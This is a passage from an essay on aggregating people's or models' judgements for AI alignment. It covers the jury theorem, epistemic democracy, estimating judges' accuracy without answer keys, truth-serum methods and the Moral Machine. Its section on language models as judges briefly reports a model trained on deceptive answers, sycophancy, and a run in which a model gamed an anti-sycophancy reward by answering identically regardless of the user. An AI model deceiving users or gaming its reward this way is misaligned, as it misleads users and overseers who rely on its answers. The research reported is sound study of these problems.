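|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
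| 11 | 87% | 84% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

A huge majority is almost always right about the ordinary questions and almost always wrong about the misleading ones, so its accuracy stays at 90 per cent however many people join. The correlation that causes this would be easy to overlook, because learning that one voter was wrong raises the chance that another was wrong only from 34 to 38 per cent. The margin of the vote doesn't help identify the misleading questions either, since a large electorate splits about 70 to 30 on both kinds.

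Dietrich and Spiekermann would keep a weaker form of the theorem. It requires only that competence tends to be high, meaning that it is at least as likely to be 0.7 as 0.3, or 0.6 as 0.4, and likewise for any two values equally far above and below 0.5. The example meets this requirement. Under this requirement, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but they are not infallible unless voters are competent on every question. A good average alone would not be enough. If voters had a competence of 0.9 on 45 per cent of questions and 0.4 on the rest, each would be right 62.5 per cent of the time. The majority of a very large group would be right only 45 per cent of the time, so a developer would do better to ask one person at random than to hold a vote.

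Opinion leaders create a similar problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann report a result by the statistician Philip Boland and colleagues about voters who sometimes copy a leader and otherwise judge for themselves with competence $p$. The majority in a very large group is certain to be right only if the probability of copying is below $1-1/(2p)$. At a competence of 0.6, that limit is one vote in six. If people copy more often than this, a mistaken leader will lead the majority to the wrong answer. A developer's briefing to every member of a panel could have the same effect.

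### Who can say that the voters are competent?

A developer who wants to rely on the theorem therefore has to show that the voters are competent, and the votes alone cannot show this. Goodin and Estlund showed in 2004 that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40, but the split does not determine which. People who disagree about what a correct answer would be will also disagree about which figure is right.

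Epistemic democrats want to defend voting without first assuming which laws are good. *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy* (Ingham, 2013) compares them with a scientist who can justify the design of an experiment without assuming the hypothesis it is meant to test. The political theorist Sean Ingham doubts that epistemic democrats can do the same. He argues that any convincing argument of this kind would have to "presuppose answers to divisive political questions" (quoted in Hannon, *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*).

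Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, finds the same circle in the history of measurement. Early chemists could trust a thermometer only if they knew its readings were correct, but they needed a trustworthy thermometer to know the temperature. Epistemic democrats likewise need to know that an election was reliable to infer that its result was correct, but they need to know whether the result was correct to check the election's reliability.

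The philosopher Fabienne Peter adds a dilemma, which Hannon discusses at length. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bridge, and the only question is whether it would be stable. If the town engineer knows the answer, a vote is pointless. If nobody has the engineer's authority on the question, it is hard to see how anyone could show that voters tend to get such questions right. Designers of AI systems face a version of this dilemma, since a team that knew the correct answers to its stakeholders' disagreements could train the system on those answers without using votes.

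Epistemic democrats reply that one can test a procedure on questions with clear answers and then trust it on less clear ones. Estlund proposes looking at disasters that every reasonable person wants to avoid, including war, famine, economic or political collapse, epidemics and genocide. Hannon adds that democracies do better than other governments at preventing mass famine and generally avoid fighting wars against each other. One can count this record in democracy's favour without settling a controversial question of justice.

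Williams objects that people disagree about which events belong on the list, and that accuracy on those events may not extend to other questions, just as a thermometer that is accurate at the boiling point of water may be wrong at other temperatures. The second objection seems more serious. Famine is easy to recognize and almost everyone opposes it, so a government can avoid famine even if its voters have no special insight into contested questions. Democracies also tend to have a free press and independent courts, which makes it hard to say how much of their record is due to voting. The evidence counts against the idea that democracies choose no better than chance, but a developer could not infer from it that a panel is competent to judge what a chatbot should say about euthanasia.

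Hannon also looks for clear cases outside politics. In the Wason selection task, people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". About 15 per cent solve it alone, but groups that discuss it succeed up to 80 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that discussion can improve reasoning when one person can demonstrate the answer to the rest. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way how a system should weigh privacy against safety, so the result may not apply to such questions.

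Other replies offer general reasons to expect competence. People who exchange arguments can correct factual errors and learn how a policy would affect others. Dietrich argues that being wrong more often than right is unstable, because a person who noticed it could reverse every judgement. But this depends on the person noticing, and someone with a mistaken view about fairness may never get the kind of correction that a weather forecaster gets the next day.

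Hannon's most modest proposal, taken from the political theorist Felix Gerlsbeck, is to ask whether a decision improved on the status quo, not whether it was the best available. People who disagree about how to end a recession can still agree that it has ended. Designers could use this test where stakeholders agree on a problem, such as an assistant that gives dangerous medical advice. They could not use it where one group objects to what another considers an improvement.

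Ingham's objection is therefore strongest for the most divisive questions, where developers also most need public input. On a question that mixes facts and values, clear cases can at least show whether a panel understands the facts.

### Authority from a procedure that beats chance

Estlund doubts that the jury theorem can justify democracy, and his own theory, epistemic proceduralism, requires much less of voters. The procedure must be better than random and must be the most accurate, or nearly the most accurate, of those that all "qualified" points of view can accept. A qualified view can be mistaken, but some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule another. If a procedure meets these conditions, people have a duty, within limits, to comply with its decisions, even the mistaken ones.

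Estlund's model is a jury trial. A jailer who privately believes a convicted prisoner is innocent should not release him, and a neighbour who believes an acquitted man is guilty should not punish him. These duties hold even if the verdict is wrong, provided the trial was a serious attempt to find the truth, with evidence, cross-examination and deliberation. Estlund thinks jailers and vigilantes would have little reason to respect verdicts reached at random.

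This theory works well for the voters who face misleading evidence on a tenth of questions. A large majority of them is right 90 per cent of the time, so all its decisions have authority, including the 10 per cent that are wrong, and nobody has to identify the wrong ones. The theory also explains why a developer with excellent judgement may not simply impose its own rules. Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better is therefore in charge.

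Epistemic proceduralism works less well when nobody can tell whether the procedure beats chance. Voters who are right 62.5 per cent of the time can produce majorities that are right only 45 per cent of the time, so good individual judgement is not enough. Williams cites Estlund's complaint that nobody can publicly establish whether voters meet Condorcet's threshold of one half without independent access to the truth. Epistemic proceduralism has the same problem in a milder form, since it needs only a modest record over many decisions. Estlund therefore relies on the test of avoiding disasters, despite its limits. A developer who followed him would have to audit the vote for fairness and also show that similar votes had done well on questions with known answers.

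### Better knowledge without an independent standard

Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, tries to keep the connection between democracy and knowledge while giving up an independent standard of correctness. She classifies Estlund's theory as what Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, because it judges procedures by how well they find answers that exist apart from them. On her view, a decision is legitimate if the process that produced it was both politically and epistemically fair. Political fairness means people have an equal chance to take part in the decision. Epistemic fairness concerns how participants produce knowledge together, which plausibly includes whether they listen to one another's evidence and respond to criticism.

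Peter gives two main reasons for dropping the standard. First, people have good grounds for different views about which outcomes are best, and respecting them as agents means letting them help judge those outcomes instead of measuring their decisions against somebody's ideal. Second, following the economist Amartya Sen, she argues that people partly work out what their needs are by talking about them, so discussion does more than uncover existing answers. In theories that aim at a correct answer, lasting disagreement tends to count as a sign that someone is mistaken, whereas Peter thinks dissent can draw attention to things nobody has yet understood.

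Her view gives validators something to check that a vote count would not reveal. Suppose a hospital asks patients to choose between two versions of an AI assistant, and several deaf patients object that both rely on phone calls. If the form has no space for their objection, the process is epistemically unfair even if every vote counts equally. A validator could discover this by asking what happened to objections, without deciding which assistant is best.

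The stakeholders who are mistaken about accidents are a harder test. If one of them had accident figures and the others refused to look, Peter can say that the process was unfair. If nobody had the figures and everyone discussed the matter openly, the choice of B was legitimate on her view. She could add that new figures would be a reason to reopen the discussion. But we would naturally say that the group had been wrong about accidents all along, and a theory without an independent standard has trouble explaining why. One can also ask why responding to criticism matters if it doesn't tend to make beliefs more accurate.

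In later work, Peter eases this difficulty by accepting that people with recognized authority on a question, such as the town engineer, should sometimes settle it. Her procedural account then applies to questions on which nobody has such authority. For an AI system, this suggests that engineers or doctors should answer the factual questions and a fair discussion should settle the rest. The parties would still have to agree on which questions are factual.

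### Noise or claims

The dispute between truth-tracking and fair procedure also runs through the mathematics of combining reward functions. In its simplest form, the reading on which people's rewards are noisy copies of a single true one says that person $i$ assigns an outcome the reward

$$r_i=r^*+b+\varepsilon_i$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that everyone shares and $\varepsilon_i$ is an individual error that averages zero. If the individual errors are independent, they tend to cancel out as more people answer, and the average approaches $r^*+b$. It reaches the true reward only if the shared error is zero. This is Dietrich's problem again, with numbers in place of votes, and more data will not solve it.

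On the other reading, there is no $r^*$. Each reward function is a claim on the system, and the designer has to balance the claims. Suppose one policy gives two people rewards of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. Adding the rewards favours the first policy, by 11 to 10. Multiplying them favours the second, by 25 to 10, and so does looking only at the worse-off person. Each formula expresses a different idea of fairness rather than estimating a true reward function.

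The same numbers can call for different treatment depending on whether they are measurements or preferences. If six thermometers in a room read 19 degrees and four read 23, the average is 20.6, and an engineer would check for a fault and perhaps add more thermometers. If those numbers are instead the temperatures ten people want, the average is the same, but their disagreement need not mean that anyone is wrong. Asking more people would not reveal the right temperature, and 20.6 might suit none of them. They might prefer to heat two rooms differently or to take turns.

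Alamdari and colleagues treat preferences as claims on the outcome. One fairness condition they study, the proportional veto core, gives each group the power to block policies in proportion to its size. A group with 40 per cent of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains slightly more than 60 per cent of all possible policies. This protects minorities from policies that they rank very low. Such protection would make little sense if the minority were merely misreading a true reward.

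A reward model trained on pooled choices does not settle which reading is right, because its scores do not distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. Both readings often apply to the same data. Some patients may want the higher of two doses because they wrongly believe it works faster, and others because they mind the side effects less. A trial could correct the first group's error, but designers should weigh the second group's preference. A ranking of the two doses combines the error with the preference, so designers would need to ask about speed and side effects separately.

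## Estimating judges' accuracy without an answer key

The result of a single vote cannot show whether the voters are competent. But if the same judges answer many questions, a statistician can, under certain assumptions, estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of who agrees with whom, without knowing any of the correct answers. This is the strongest technical candidate for escaping the circle, because the estimates do not depend on anyone's opinion of the judges.

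### Learning from who agrees with whom

The method comes from medicine. Several clinicians who question the same patient may record different answers, and often nobody can find out which is true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates anyway. EM stands for expectation–maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the judges' errors, as the documentation from the data-labelling company Toloka explains. A program typically goes through these steps:

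1. It takes the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Treating those guesses as correct, it works out how often each judge gives each answer when the truth is yes and when the truth is no. This produces an error table for every judge.
3. It uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question, giving more weight to judges who seem accurate.
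4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose two judges who are right 90 per cent of the time say yes, three who are right 60 per cent of the time say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The probability that the answer is yes is then 96 per cent. The same model also works with diagnostic tests in place of human judges, according to the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language.

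### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges answer the same long list of yes/no questions. Judge $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whether the true answer is yes or no. Given the true answers, the judges' errors are independent.

Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{ij}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Doubling this and subtracting one gives

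$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

Let $q_i=2p_i-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. Then

$$q_1q_2=0.48,\qquad q_1q_3=0.32,\qquad q_2q_3=0.24$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives $q_1^2=0.64$. If $q_1$ is 0.8, then $q_2$ is 0.6 and $q_3$ is 0.4, so the judges' accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

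But $q_1$ could also be −0.8, which would make $q_2$ −0.6 and $q_3$ −0.4, and the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These accuracies fit the agreement rates equally well. For example, judges 1 and 2 would both be right 2 per cent of the time and both wrong 72 per cent of the time, so they would still agree 74 per cent of the time. More questions would not show which set of accuracies is correct, because reversing every true answer and every judge's accuracy leaves all the agreement rates unchanged.

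To choose between the two solutions, an analyst must assume that the judges do better than chance, which is also one of the jury theorem's premises. This assumption is built into step 1 of the EM procedure, which starts from the majority's answers. The analyst still needs to assume much less than before, because knowing that any one of the three judges beats chance is enough to settle the accuracy of all three. A short answer key would also work. If judge 1 gets a single known question right, that favours an accuracy of 0.9 over 0.1 by nine to one, provided the question is of the same kind as the rest.

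### When judges share a bias

The derivation also assumed that the judges err independently. Three judges give three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so no data are left over to test this. With a fourth judge, there are six rates and four unknowns. If errors are independent, $(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{34}-1)$ should equal $(2a_{13}-1)(2a_{24}-1)$, and a mismatch would suggest that some judges share mistakes.

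This test would not detect a bias that all the judges share. Suppose the three are checking whether a chatbot's answers are accurate, but each responds to how confident an answer sounds. They recognize a confident tone 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Their agreement rates are the same as before, so the method gives the same accuracy estimates, whatever the relationship between tone and truth.

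| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Actual accuracy if tone matches truth 75% of the time | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Actual accuracy if tone matches truth 25% of the time | 30% | 35% | 40% |

The method estimates how well the judges detect whatever they are all responding to. Their answers don't show whether that is accuracy or tone, and adding a fourth judge with the same habit wouldn't help, because its answers would fit the same pattern.

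A bias that only some judges share can even make the formula rank the best judge last. Suppose judge 1 is right 90 per cent of the time, while judges 2 and 3 are right 70 per cent of the time and always give the same answer as each other. Judge 1 agrees with each of them on 66 per cent of questions. The formula then estimates judges 2 and 3 to be 100 per cent accurate and judge 1 to be 66 per cent accurate.

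People do share errors of this kind. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which 80 people read a language model's written reasoning and answered 50 questions about how the model had really reached its conclusions. On 25 questions, at least half of them chose the same answer, far more agreement than chance would produce, but that answer was right on only 40 per cent of those questions.

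### Rewarding honest answers

Dražen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a different approach in 2004 by asking people for a second piece of information. In his Bayesian truth serum, each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns a score of

$$\log\frac{\text{actual share giving the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

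where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents earn a further score for accurate predictions. If 30 per cent of employees admit to having padded an expense claim and everyone predicted 20 per cent, an admission scores $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. A denial scores $\log(0.7/0.8)$, about −0.13.

The scheme rewards honesty because people's own opinions and conduct are evidence about everyone else's. An employee who has padded a claim has some reason to think that padding is common and that colleagues who haven't done it will underestimate how common it is. So that employee should expect "yes" to be the answer most likely to prove surprisingly common. An employee who hasn't padded a claim has the corresponding reason to answer "no". Prelec proved that in a large population whose members share the same background assumptions, nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else answers honestly.

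The "truth" in "Bayesian truth serum" means sincerity, and the method needs no fact beyond what respondents privately think. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, describe it as suited to opinions, tastes and behaviour, although they tested it mainly by asking people which items they recognized. Some items did not exist, so the researchers could detect exaggeration.

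Sincerity makes the input to an aggregate more faithful, which is valuable to developers who want stakeholders' real preferences. But a person can earn as much for a sincere prejudice as for a sincere insight.

### Surprisingly popular answers

The second piece of information can also help find correct answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expected others to answer. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. The capital is Harrisburg, and the people who knew this expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted, and the surprisingly popular rule chooses whichever answer does that.

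Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by treating each vote as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose 60 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 per cent would if it were. Everyone knows both figures but not which situation is real, so their predictions fall somewhere in between. If 60 per cent actually say yes, that is below the average prediction, so the answer is no.

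They also prove that votes and confidence ratings alone cannot do this, even when everyone reasons perfectly. Their proof compares a model of the Philadelphia question with a model of a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. The predictions in the table follow from the probabilities the two models assign.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
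| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions differ. An analyst who saw just the first three rows could not tell which question had which answer.

The researchers tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of students and others at two universities judged statements about state capitals, 39 online workers answered trivia questions, and 25 dermatologists looked at pictures of skin lesions that biopsies had identified as benign or malignant. Art professionals and graduate students estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for trivia, where people mostly predicted close splits, so the rule had few chances to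 overturn a majority.

The art results show how the surprisingly popular rule corrects a shared bias. People know that expensive works are rare, so most guess low when they see an unfamiliar one. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of valuing it above $30,000, but there was only a 10 per cent chance that a majority of the professionals would do so. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50 per cent to about 25. It can correct a bias in this way when respondents expect that bias in one another's answers. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may choose the wrong answer if the available evidence is misleading.

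### Language models as judges

Because language models can answer the same question many times at little cost, AI researchers have adopted all these methods. In a 2024 workshop paper, Yao, Mathew and colleagues extended the Dawid–Skene model to combine answers from several models. More recent work also uses agreement to train models.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score an answer by how much it helps another model predict what other participants will say. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate, and then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions was about a sixtieth of its size. They used correct answers only to measure the results. Their theory shows that the method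 rewards honesty when the other participants are honest, but they leave open what happens if participants collude.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum itself as a reward to reduce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's opinions. For each true/false question, they sampled 64 answers from one model, each with a prediction, and scored them against one another. In the main experiment, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and accuracy in those cases rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Results on the same questions were weaker for four other models, three of which barely changed.

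Mytsyk and colleagues encounter the three judges' problem in another form. They prove that the part of the reward based on answers would be just as high if the model always reported the opposite of what it believed. Training favours the truth only because the model starts out mostly truthful. In two runs, the model came to give the same answer regardless of the user's opinion, so it scored perfectly for resisting pressure. The failure was visible only in its accuracy on questions with known answers.

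In both studies, the models probably knew many of the right answers but had learned to report something else. Qiu and colleagues found that their training had little effect on models that nobody had taught to deceive. Mytsyk and colleagues write that their results "say nothing about correctness", because the same reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

Agreement is much less useful when the models don't know the answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers per question from each of five openly available models and combined them using five rules, including the surprisingly popular rule. No rule consistently beat a single answer across tests of factual knowledge, common sense, expert questions and forecasting. On 35 very hard exam questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent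 of the time. On other questions the rule favoured the correct answer, so someone without the answer key could not have known whether to follow it or reverse it.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame correlated errors. They gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Although no choice was correct, some pairs of models agreed noticeably more often than they would by chance.

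Other tests have found the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the votes did not show which. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that consensus could outperform a trained checker of reasoning steps, but on 4 of 198 problems every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer because all had adopted the same convention or assumption.

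### Using the methods on questions of value

Prelec and colleagues suggest using their rule where nobody can verify the answer, such as when a panel judges artistic merit. Yet all 490 items in their experiments had known answers. In the art study, respondents also gave each work a thumbs up or thumbs down and predicted how others would respond, but the paper analyses only their answers about price. Those can be checked against the market price, but it is hard to see how the researchers could have scored the thumbs for accuracy, since there is no agreed record of which paintings deserve approval.

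It is reasonable to test a method's accuracy on questions with known answers. But extending the results to values requires a reason to think that moral truth affects people's votes as geographical truth does. Fewer people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania than would if it were true, because some of them have learned that the capital is Harrisburg. To apply the rule to "it is wrong to eat meat", one would have to believe that more people would say so if it were true than if it were false. Someone who thinks people can perceive moral truths might accept this, but the votes could not confirm it.

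An opinion can also be surprisingly popular for reasons unrelated to truth. Suppose 30 per cent of a town's residents privately think that a council chatbot should give immigrants worse service. Most of them keep quiet about it, so residents predict, on average, that only 15 per cent will express this view in an anonymous survey. The rule would select the prejudiced answer. It might also have selected the view of early opponents of slavery in a place where people underestimated their numbers.

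Dawid and Skene's method has a related difficulty, because it treats every disagreement as somebody's error. For example, three people might rate whether a chatbot's replies are rude. Two come from the same city and always agree, while the third grew up in another country and agrees with them 66 per cent of the time. The method would estimate the first two raters' accuracy at 100 per cent and the third's at 66 per cent. But if rudeness depends on local custom, the third rater may have made no mistakes. A developer who weighted the ratings by these estimates would ignore her and, without realising it, decide whose manners count.

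The methods can still improve an aggregate of values. A rater who clicks at random agrees with everyone about half the time on yes/no questions, so the rater's estimated accuracy is near 50 per cent whether or not the questions have right answers. Developers can reasonably discard those ratings. They can also put factual questions, such as which of two doses works faster, to people likely to know the answers, and use the predictions to find an informed minority. But they would need to ask a person why she disagreed before treating her low score as a sign of error.

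## The Moral Machine and a food charity, where models of people vote

Dawid and Skene treated disagreement as error. Designers who think people simply want different things can instead count each person's view as a vote. Asking everyone about every decision would take too long, so some designers learn a statistical model of each person from a sample of choices and count the model's predictions as that person's ballot. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. Overlapping teams of researchers, many of them at Carnegie Mellon University, have built two such systems, one for self-driving cars and one for a food charity, and checked them in very different ways.

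### Dilemmas for a self-driving car

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each session has 13 dilemmas, and in each one the visitor picks which of two outcomes they would prefer. In one dilemma, the car will kill either pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a doctor and a cat, or its passengers, including a girl and two elderly people.

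In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these comparisons, from 1,303,778 visitors, to build a system that could choose for the car. They argue that such decisions are hard to automate mainly because nobody has formally specified "ground-truth ethical principles", which philosophers have debated for centuries. They propose aggregating people's opinions instead. The system would choose only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle it.

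The method has four steps:

1. Collect. People compare pairs of outcomes. For the Moral Machine, 23 numbers describe each outcome, including how many characters of each of 20 types it involves, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. Learn. For each person, a program estimates how much weight the person gives to each feature.
3. Summarize. The program averages everyone's weights to get a single set.
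4. Aggregate. When a dilemma arises, the car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

In step 2, the model puts the probability that person $i$ prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ at

$$\Phi\big(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the person's list of weights and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two outcomes have equal scores, the probability is 50 per cent. If $x$ scores one point more, it is 84 per cent.

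Step 4 doesn't seem to involve a voting rule, and Noothigattu and colleagues prove that it doesn't need one, because plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar rules would all pick the outcome with the highest score. This doesn't resolve the dispute over the nine stakeholders, where plurality chose policy A and the Borda count chose B. The theorem applies to rankings that come from a single averaged model, and the nine stakeholders' rankings could not have come from one. The rules agree in step 4 because step 3 has already replaced all the voters with one average voter. Averaging is therefore the real aggregation rule, and the theorem gives no reason to think it fair.

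Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose two voters' weights favour swerving by 0.8 points each, and a third voter's weights favour staying on course by 2 points. The average favours staying on course by about 0.13 points. But the models predict that the first two voters would each choose to swerve 79 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent of the time, so swerving would get 53 per cent of the votes on average. In this model, a large score means that someone chooses consistently, so averaging gives more influence to people who apply a strict rule than to people who hesitate.

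### What the accuracy figures measure

The designers first tested the method on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They compared the system's choices with what they call the desired winner, which they found by ranking the options with each voter's model and applying the Borda count to all the rankings. Perfect accuracy would therefore mean only that the system always chose the option the voters' modelled preferences would elect.

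In the main test, 20 voters with 10 weights each chose among five options, so a random choice would have matched the desired winner 20 per cent of the time. Weights learned from 30 comparisons per voter produced the desired winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4 per cent. In a separate test of step 3, averaging the true weights produced the desired winner up to 93.9 per cent of the time as the number of voters grew.

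The Moral Machine data were harder to learn from, with 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per visitor. When the designers doubled the simulated features to 20, accuracy with 30 comparisons fell to 74.6 per cent. Doubling the number of voters to 40, with 10 features, raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent. But Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 comparisons may be too few for truly accurate models of individuals. They cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each model can learn from everyone's answers.

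They could test only step 3 on the real data. Over 3,000 dilemmas, the averaged weights picked the same outcome as a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. They could not test step 2 this way because nobody knows what the actual 1.3 million people would have chosen.

The 98.2 per cent accuracy is good evidence that averaging is an acceptable shortcut for a car that has a split second to decide. It does not show that the models describe the visitors correctly, because both sides of the comparison use the same models. The accuracy also does not depend on whether the preferences are good. If someone reversed the sign of every learned weight, each model would prefer whatever its visitor had found worse. In every two-option dilemma, the system and the Borda vote would both switch to the other outcome, and the accuracy would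 still be 98.2 per cent.

Elections offer a version of the missing test, because people actually voted. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) uses language models to emulate voters in three US presidential elections. It points out that better predictions of individuals don't necessarily improve predictions for a group. Suppose a model gives each of ten voters a 60 per cent chance of choosing one candidate. If the program runs the model a hundred times for each voter and records the most frequent answer, it will probably give that candidate nearly all ten votes. Averaging the probabilities would give the candidate 60 per cent of the vote. A developer who had tested only the individual models might not notice the difference.

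Noothigattu and colleagues accept that Moral Machine visitors may be poorly informed or may answer hastily, but they believe that much of this noise cancels out when the system combines many people. They also quote an earlier suggestion that an aggregate might be morally better than any individual because it washes out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". This is again the truth-tracking argument, which doesn't require a formal statement of moral truth, since a truth could exist that nobody has written down. But a mistake that most visitors share, such as undervaluing elderly people, would stay in the weights however many people took part.

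### From opinion to obligation

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to the whole approach on logical grounds. People's preferences are facts about them, and facts alone don't imply that anyone ought to do anything. For example, "Few people are honest" does not imply that dishonesty is ethical. They see nothing wrong with treating the Moral Machine's results as a summary of a culture's preferences, but they call it the naturalistic fallacy to infer that a car ought to act on them.

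A designer could repair the argument by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery and racism. Suppose a culture values members of an ethnic minority less than other people. The Moral Machine's dilemmas don't mention race, so its results would omit this common prejudice and would not be an accurate record of the culture. Leaving race out is also an ethical choice that the voters did not make. The results would not be an ethical standard either, because nobody has examined the preferences that remain.

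This objection is strong against anyone who claims that the car's choices are morally correct. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions. They admit that their features are contentious, because it is doubtful that gender or profession should affect who lives and because the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They also hope to add ethical and legal principles over time and to use the vote only where those principles don't settle the matter. This plan is close to Rawls's quasi-pure case, in which principles set limits and a vote decides within them. It relies on the premise that a fair vote should settle what agreed principles leave open, which is different from the premise that Kim and colleagues reject.

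That premise avoids the fallacy, but it requires an actual fair vote, and the Moral Machine was not one. Researchers created the website to study how people make ethical decisions, and Noothigattu and colleagues realized afterwards that they could also use the data to automate such decisions. Only people who happened to visit the site voted, though a self-driving car could also hit people who had never heard of it. Rawls's pure procedural justice requires people to carry out the fair procedure, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without knowing it was taking place.

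### How much a minority gets

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how averaging affects people who disagree with the majority. They imagine a population of two groups, each made up of people with identical preferences, and look only at the dilemmas on which the groups disagree. They also assume that the dilemmas are spread evenly, with no kind of trade-off more common than another. Each group's weights can then be pictured as an arrow, and the angle between the two arrows grows as the groups disagree more. The averaged arrow lies between them, but closer to the majority's than the groups' sizes alone would suggest.

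The figures below follow from their model for a minority of 30 per cent when everyone answers honestly.

| Dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Share of those dilemmas that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority always gets less than its proportional 30 per cent, and the shortfall is largest where the groups are furthest apart. It still does better under averaging than under a separate majority vote on each dilemma, which it would lose every time. If voters always follow their weights and there are only two options, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, so the accuracy test would count every dilemma that the minority won under averaging as an error.

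The minority fares worse if people exaggerate. The majority can misstate its own weights by just enough to cancel the minority's influence, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the two groups reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed dilemma. With a 30 per cent minority, such an equilibrium exists unless the groups disagree on about 86 per cent of dilemmas or more. The proof assumes that people report their weights directly and know how large each group is. Moral Machine visitors did not, so this part of the criticism applies mainly to future systems whose users know that they are voting.

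The alternatives have problems too. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in the two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person's weights at random gives the minority its proportional share and gives nobody a reason to lie. This is the same lottery as Estlund's drawing of one citizen's name, and economists have long objected that it leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile people whose values conflict, and they suggest adding channels for debate. Their criticism also assumes that a minority should win its proportional share of disputes, a standard that no vote produced. Someone who thinks majorities should prevail would conclude from the same figures that the minority has too much power.

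### A matching rule for donated food

Noothigattu and colleagues respond to worries about careless voters by citing a project whose voters knew the subject well. The project involved 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. When a donor calls, an employee chooses an organization to receive the food, such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. Employees often chose whichever organization was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipient organizations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to needier places might mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

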